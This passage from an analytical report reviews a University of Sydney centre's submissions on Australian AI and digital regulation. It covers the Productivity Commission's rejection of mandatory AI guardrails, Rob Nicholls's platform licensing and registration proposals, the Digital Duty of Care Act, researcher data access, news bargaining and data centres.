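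It objected to the mandatory guardrails in particular, on several grounds. The government had written them without first finding out what existing law didn't cover. They would have classed every general-purpose model above an unspecified technical threshold as high-risk, which could have included common chatbots. They would also have regulated processes, such as testing and record-keeping, rather than outcomes. Makers of medical devices already have similar duties, so a second set could add costs without making patients safer.

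Regulation could also discourage a useful technology. The Commission thinks AI will probably raise multifactor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over a decade. By its rough estimate, this would add A$116 billion to Australia's GDP. It cites Europe's privacy law as a warning about broad regulation. According to one study, the number of new apps entering the market fell by half after the law was introduced, but the Commission acknowledges that most of the evidence on the law is short-term. The A$116 billion is also an estimate of what AI as a whole might add, so it doesn't show how much the guardrails would have cost.

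In the August 2025 interview, Weatherall responded mainly by arguing that spending years on reviews was too slow for a technology that changes this fast. She supported reform of consumer and privacy law, which the Commission's approach also allows, but wanted baseline rules for responsible development and use straight away, alongside those reforms.

The ADM+S submission adds a stronger reason, arguing that AI systems and their supply chains are so complex and opaque that existing laws are extremely difficult to apply to them. Suppose an employer's AI system rejects a job applicant because of her ethnicity. Discrimination law already forbids this, but she has to show what happened, and the employer may have bought the system from a company that built it on someone else's model. If nobody had to test the system or keep records, she may never find the evidence. Process rules that require testing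 and records could therefore make it possible to enforce the law against discriminatory outcomes.

The Productivity Commission accepted that AI can make liability harder to establish. But it replied that the guardrails would be unnecessary in some high-risk uses and insufficient in others, and that only a review of each law could show which. The Human Technology Institute, another participant in the inquiry, proposed a compromise: running a quick review alongside work on the guardrails. The Commission rejected this too, because the government would still have designed the guardrails before it knew where the gaps were.

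The reviews partly support both sides. The medicines regulator, whose review the Commission holds up as a model, found existing law "largely appropriate" for AI. But in many of its findings it called for more review or consultation, some of it running into 2026, which is the delay that worried Weatherall. The Commission has a good case against the guardrails as the government drafted them in 2024. Its case is weaker against a short set of duties to test systems and keep records, which could be much cheaper and would help people use the laws the Commission prefers. It is unclear whether Weatherall's baseline would have been that modest, because the published account of her interview doesn't list what the baseline would include.

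### AI and critical infrastructure

Rob Nicholls made a narrower submission in 2026 to a review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The Act places security duties on those responsible for assets that the country depends on, such as electricity and banking systems. According to a summary in the University of Sydney's *Research Publications and Outputs*, Nicholls argued that the Act doesn't explicitly cover AI services or content delivery networks, which are servers that keep copies of websites close to their users. The Act lists space technology as a sector but defines no critical assets within it.

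His best evidence is a June 2021 outage at Akamai, one of the delivery networks, which disabled three of Australia's four major banks for four hours. For AI, he pointed to the dependence of healthcare and financial decisions on services hosted in the United States. This danger is plausible, but the summary doesn't include an AI failure comparable to the Akamai outage. How serious such a failure would be depends on whether a hospital or bank could quickly switch providers or return to manual work.

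Nicholls also complained that Parliament tends to act after the damage is done, and he wanted the law to anticipate threats instead. Parliament made four major sets of amendments to the Act between 2021 and 2024, some in response to the data breaches at the telecommunications company Optus and the health insurer Medibank.

His proposal fits the Commission's method fairly well, even though the Centre's co-director wanted new baseline rules. He found a gap in an existing law and asked the government to fill it. The remaining difficulty is how to word the amendment. Naming "AI services" would be clear but would single out one technology, while a rule for any digital service on which essential systems depend would last longer but could cover far more companies.

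### Who wrote what, and who has cited it

Several groups at the University write to governments about AI, and Weatherall belongs to more than one of them. The table separates the documents discussed here from closely related ones.

| Submission | Date | Authors | Made for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK copyright and AI consultation | 20 February 2025 | Weatherall and Flew | The Centre |
| Productivity Commission questionnaire | 2025 | University of Sydney | The University as a whole |
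| Productivity Commission, two interim reports | 2025 | Weatherall and colleagues | The Centre |
| Productivity Commission, data and technology only | 2025 | Sheard and colleagues | Almost certainly ADM+S |
| Critical infrastructure review | 2026 | Nicholls | In the Centre's collection, written in the first person |

The three AI submissions that Weatherall led for ADM+S in 2024 came before the Centre opened, as did a 2023 paper by Sydney scholars of media and politics. Flew also wrote to the Australian Research Council in April 2025 about its grants program. That response, which is in the Centre's collection, discusses the effect of AI on the arts and humanities, but its subject is research funding rather than AI regulation.

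Official recognition has gone mostly to Weatherall and ADM+S. The Productivity Commission received 774 submissions and lists the Centre's as number 598. The Commission's chapter on AI regulation cites the ADM+S submission three times, but neither that chapter nor the one on copyright cites the Centre's. Its list of the people and organisations it met includes Weatherall and ADM+S but not the Centre. The government's March 2026 response doesn't mention the Centre either.

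In mid-July 2026, the University library's list of the Centre's work included no submission to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Centre's members may have given evidence later or in their own names. Nicholls had appeared that May before a separate inquiry into data centres in New South Wales.

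## What has it proposed for digital platforms, news and data centres?

The Centre's most ambitious proposal is platform licensing, which would require large digital platforms to hold a licence to operate in Australia. Rob Nicholls made the case in *Australia's Right to Regulate Technology*, which the Centre published on 4 February 2026. Banks, broadcasters, energy companies and telecommunications companies already work under licensing or registration rules, and Nicholls calls it an anomaly that platforms don't. Delia Rickard's review of online safety law, the Australian Government's *Report of the Statutory Review of the Online Safety Act 2021* (2025), had already suggested considering both a licensing scheme and a domestic presence for major platforms.

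### Why platforms are hard to sue

A global platform is usually a group of companies. One may own the software and another may hold the contracts with users, while the Australian subsidiary does little more than sell advertising. When Australians are harmed, a regulator has to work out which company was responsible. The subsidiary can say that it doesn't control the algorithm, and the parent that it did nothing in Australia. Nicholls says regulators have repeatedly faced such arguments, and that publicly funded courts spend a lot of time testing them.

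One of Nicholls's examples is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. He dates the harm to 2015 and the settlement with Australia's privacy regulator to 2024. The regulator sued Facebook's American parent and its Irish company in 2020. The parent, now called Meta, argued that it didn't carry on business in Australia. It lost on appeal in 2022, but the argument over jurisdiction continued until 2023. In December 2024, Meta agreed to pay A$50 million.

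Under Nicholls's scheme, the law would make each platform group designate one principal entity and would hold that entity liable for what related companies do. It would also apply expressly to overseas conduct that affects Australians. The privacy regulator could then have sued the principal entity and gone straight to whether Facebook had broken the law, which might have saved about three years. But the regulator didn't go to court for the first five years, so this part of the scheme could not have saved the full nine.

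A principal entity would not settle every cross-border dispute. In Ruminants' 2026 podcast interview *Dr Rob Nicholls*, Nicholls discussed the online safety regulator's case against X over a video of a bishop's stabbing in a Sydney church. X blocked the video in Australia, but people could still reach it through a virtual private network. Nicholls said the court accepted that the case had a sufficient connection to Australia but found that X had acted reasonably. X was already before the court, and the difficulty was how far an Australian order should reach abroad.

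The federal Parliament can make laws only on subjects the Constitution gives it. Nicholls relies on its powers over telecommunications, corporations, and trade and commerce, supported where relevant by the external affairs power. The corporations power looks the most straightforward, because it covers foreign corporations as well as local trading ones. However, the High Court can still strike down a law on a permitted subject if the law unjustifiably burdens the implied freedom of political communication, which is probably the harder test for a licence to run a social network.

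### How a licence would enforce a duty of care

A digital duty of care would require platforms to take steps to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Nicholls supports the duty but thinks it remains abstract until a regulator can monitor compliance and punish breaches. He proposes writing it into the conditions of a licence. Platforms would have to assess risks, maintain adequate staff and systems, report on what they do, offer human review and redress, and remain fit to hold the licence.

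In the Cambridge Analytica case, a risk assessment might have asked what data an outside app could collect about a user's friends. The regulator could have read the answer and ordered a change before anyone misused the data. If the company ignored the order, the regulator could have moved to stronger penalties and eventually suspended or revoked the licence. Unlike a lawsuit years later, this process offers a chance to prevent the harm, but it only works if the regulator has enough expertise to notice a bad answer.

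Nicholls also cites laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea as evidence that licensing is feasible. These laws show that rich economies can impose duties on platforms in advance, but they are weaker evidence for licensing itself. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, makes foreign platforms appoint a legal representative but doesn't require them to obtain a licence.

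### Objections to licensing

Nicholls most easily answers the objection to the licence fee, since he suggested in the interview that a perpetual licence might cost one dollar. In the report, he treats the expense of good behaviour as an ordinary cost of doing business. Most of the expense would come from the licence conditions, because audits and risk assessments need staff. Meta can afford these more easily than a new competitor can, so the threshold for needing a licence matters a great deal.

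Free expression is a more serious problem. A government that can close a platform has power over the speech of everyone who uses it, and a platform that fears losing its licence may delete lawful posts to please the regulator. Nicholls's general answer is that most of the power over platforms is the power to take them to court, and he trusts federal judges to decide cases on their merits. This is less reassuring for licensing than for fines, because a regulator could threaten a licence without filing a case.

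Platforms would also come to depend on government permission. Nicholls supports this, describing access to the Australian market as a privilege that depends on safety and compliance with the law. He compares platforms with telecommunications companies. Companies that own telecommunications infrastructure need individual licences, while online content providers operate under a class licence, a set of rules that automatically covers a whole category of business. He wants the largest content providers to need individual licences too. Fixed criteria and court appeals would limit political discretion, but revoking a platform's licence would still harm the small businesses and community groups that rely on it, and a regulator might never dare to do this to a large platform.

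The last objection is trade. The Australian Government's *Government response to the Independent Review of the Online Safety Act 2021*, published on 14 April 2026, rejected both licensing and a compulsory local presence. It said a local presence might conflict with trade obligations, and described licensing as a significant change to regulation across government. Nicholls recalled this slightly differently in the interview, saying that licensing was rejected because of the free trade agreement with the United States.

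Nicholls replies that the rule would also cover TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is Chinese, and any Australian network that grew large enough. That answers a complaint of discrimination against American companies. But the agreement separately bars each country from making the other's suppliers set up a local office or company before they can sell services across the border. That ban has exceptions, but equal treatment isn't enough to satisfy it. Nicholls adds that the United States has already breached the agreement by imposing tariffs, which is a reasonable political point but not a legal answer.

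### Registration as a first step

In June 2026 Nicholls (2026), in *Supplementary Report*, offered platform registration as an alternative. Feedback had suggested that licensing would attract more support if there were a simpler first step. Registration would have to meet three tests:

- an entity in Australia can sue and be sued;
- there is a link between that entity and the products and services provided in Australia;
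- the entity has the financial capacity to pay for the consequences of legal or regulatory action.

Nicholls uses Norman Swan, a well-known Australian medical broadcaster, as an example of someone who should be able to sue in Australia. If scammers used a fake video of Swan to advertise a useless treatment, the first test would give him a company to sue, the second would stop that company from saying that another company runs the advertising, and the third would stop the group from registering an empty shell company. Nicholls contrasts this with Andrew Forrest, who had to sue in the United States over fake cryptocurrency advertisements. Google and Forrest's company Tattarang both help to fund the Centre, and Google would need a licence or registration.

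The government did support requiring major platforms to have a contact point in Australia for receiving legal documents. The table compares that with Nicholls's two proposals.

| Arrangement | Can receive legal documents | Local entity liable for the services | Assurance it can pay | Licence conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact point | Yes | Not required | Not required | No |
| Platform registration | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
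| Platform licensing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Registration without licence conditions would make it easier to sue after harm has happened but would not directly prevent it. The regulator also could not threaten suspension. The one-dollar licence that Nicholls described in the interview has the same limitation. It is effectively registration, because its only obligation is to have a responsible local entity.

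Registration doesn't avoid the trade problem either, though the name may sound less severe to ministers. Its first test requires an entity in Australia, and two months earlier the government had turned down a compulsory local presence, a requirement ministers had linked to trade.

### The duty of care becomes law

The government went ahead with the duty of care but did not include a licence. It published an issues paper on 26 May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia evolving online safety duty of care* (2026). The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) announced a draft bill on 8 September, and Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November.

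The Act contains much of what Nicholls wanted from licence conditions. Platforms must detect and reduce risks from harmful content and write a risk assessment every year (Smalley, 2026, *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*). The government needed the Greens' support to pass the bill in the Senate, and in return it raised the maximum penalty from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue (ABC News, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*). For a company with global revenue of A$100 billion, the new maximum is A$5 billion.

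The Greens also won users a right to sue platforms directly, as Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026) reported. This right weakens the argument that only a licence can make the duty enforceable, but it strengthens the argument for registration. Meta spent about three years disputing whether Australian courts could hear a case against its parent company, and most individual users could not afford to keep going that long, as a government regulator could.

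Nicholls thinks some users could have sued even before the Act. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury awarded US$6 million against Meta and Google for harming a young user through addictive design. Australian law makes manufacturers liable for defective goods without proof of negligence, and it treats software as a good, so he argues that an addictive app could count as a defective good. The same network used through a web browser would be a service, so this liability wouldn't apply. His colleague Kimberlee Weatherall is more doubtful about existing law. She and two co-authors wrote in July that product safety rules don't extend to online service providers, and that it was unclear whether general negligence law would help.

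Critics of the Act repeated the objections to licensing. The American ambassador, David Brat, said the Act would burden American companies disproportionately and push platforms to censor lawful speech. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, called it "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. A licensing bill would presumably have met at least as much resistance.

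### What this would mean for AI companies

Nicholls wrote both reports about platforms. The February report's abstract mentions AI in only one sentence, which describes the issue as "also critical" for AI deployment. The same enforcement problem readily applies to AI. For example, an Australian might use a chatbot that one company trained in California and another company sells access to in Sydney. Registration would give the user someone local to sue.

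Whether AI companies would need a licence depends on how the law defines a platform. In the interview, Nicholls proposed licensing businesses that meet two existing definitions, one for content services and one for social media. A standalone chatbot would probably not meet the social media definition. The law would also have to specify who registers when a bank builds its chatbot on another company's model. The Digital Duty of Care Act already covers AI chatbots, so its duty applies more widely than that version of the licence would.

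### Researchers' access to platform data

Weatherall's July article addresses another weakness in the duty of care, that outsiders can't easily tell whether a platform is meeting it. In *Australia wants a ‘digital duty of care’*, Carah, Weatherall and Angus (2026) call for "platform observability", the ability of researchers, regulators and the public to see what platforms do over time and at scale. Weatherall's co-authors work at universities in Queensland, and the article was not a submission by the Centre.

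In the broadcast era, anyone could watch a program, and independent agencies measured its audience. A social media feed is different for every user and may disappear within hours. The platform sells the advertising, measures the results and reports on itself. An explanation of why one person saw a gambling advertisement doesn't show who else saw it, or whether the platform aimed it at people with an addiction.

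The paper proposes three protections. Platforms should not be able to retaliate against legitimate research in the public interest. They should have to provide useful data that researchers can export, with no limits on publishing the research. Australians should have stronger rights to download their own data and donate it to research. Donation creates privacy risks because a person's feed also contains information about friends who never agreed to donate it. Cambridge Analytica's data came from a quiz app built by a university researcher. Access therefore needs rules about who may hold the data and how they protect it.

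The government took up part of this in its September draft, which included data access for approved researchers, according to the law firm Lander & Rogers. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists data access schemes and "sock puppet identities", or fake accounts, under research and data access. Who approves the researchers matters, because Carah and colleagues complain that platforms already choose who may study them and what those researchers can see.

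### Competition and payment for news

According to the International Bar Association's *Digital platform regulatory reforms in Australia*, the government began consulting on two further sets of rules for platforms in late 2024. The first was a competition regime that would place duties on powerful platforms without waiting for them to break the law. Nicholls supports the regime, and has written with Ian Brown and Chris Marsden about interoperability, which means making a dominant service work with rival services. He said in the interview that the government remained committed to the regime but had not released a draft law.

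The second was the News Bargaining Incentive, a proposed charge on large platforms, which they could reduce by making deals with Australian news publishers. Under the older News Media Bargaining Code, a platform could try to avoid paying by removing news. The proposed charge would apply whether or not a platform carried news.

Flew, Nicholls and three colleagues responded on 18 December 2025. Their main recommendation, according to the University of Sydney, was to consider extending the incentive from social media and search to major generative AI services. If a chatbot's summary of a news story satisfies a reader who would otherwise have visited the publisher's site, the publisher loses advertising revenue or a possible subscriber. The case for this extension is weaker for AI services that people mainly use to write code or edit photographs, but a charge on a company's total revenue would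 not reflect that difference.

The authors nevertheless wanted a broad charge, based on the whole corporate group's gross Australian revenue. This would stop a group from reducing its charge by spreading sales across several companies, much as a principal entity would stop it from spreading legal responsibility. Including the 10% goods and services tax in that revenue is harder to justify, because companies pass that money on to the government. The authors also suggested that small publishers could bargain together, and that publishers should report how much money they receive and how they spend it.

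It is unclear whether the government will extend the incentive to AI services.

### Misinformation and simulated users

Australia has a voluntary code on disinformation and misinformation for digital platforms. In a submission to its 2025 review, Francesco Bailo, Flew, Nicholls and Daniel Gozman argued that the code confuses two kinds of harm. A false cancer cure can injure the person who believes it. Many misleading articles together can make reliable information harder for everyone to find, even if no single article does much damage. They proposed holding platforms responsible for the first harm through content moderation, and having them contribute to monitoring the whole information ecosystem to address the second.

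The monitoring would use personas, or simulated user profiles. Researchers might create a retired farmer in Queensland and a student in Melbourne, give each a plausible history of interests, and record what several platforms recommend to them. If unreliable sources rose from 4% to 9% of recommendations during an election campaign, that would be a warning sign even if no post broke a rule. The method doesn't require real people's browsing histories, which fits the proposal's aim of protecting "epistemic rights", broadly people's rights to find information and form their own beliefs.

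It also avoids deleting lawful posts just because they lower the overall quality of information. But someone would still have to decide which sources are unreliable, and that judgement would be politically contentious. Platforms might also detect the personas and show them cleaner feeds than real users get.

The government has since acted mainly on the first kind of harm. Commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) found little in the September draft of the duty of care to suggest that it would cover risks to democracy or elections in practice, because the draft framed safety in terms of harmful content and conduct. The provisions on fake accounts could still help, since persona-based monitoring needs fake accounts.

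### Data centres

The Centre's work on data centres is more recent and less developed. Nicholls and the chemist Deanna D'Alessandro gave evidence to the New South Wales inquiry on 8 May 2026 and answered the committee's follow-up questions in writing. Their answers refer to specific legislation, corporate structures and comparisons with other countries. Corporate structure matters because different companies may own a data centre, run it and rent the computers inside, which can make it hard to decide who should be responsible for its use of power and water.

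Nicholls had already written a 2025 report linking the growth of AI data centres to risks for Australian pollinators. The link through climate change is plausible but indirect. Generating some of the electricity that data centres use produces emissions, which add slightly to the warming that affects bees and other insects. Attributing a local decline in pollinators to a particular data centre's emissions would be very difficult. Direct effects such as land clearing would be easier to measure and to regulate through planning rules.

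Nicholls and D'Alessandro noted that New South Wales was still developing parts of its policy, and they offered to provide more evidence. It is unclear whether the state government has changed anything in response.
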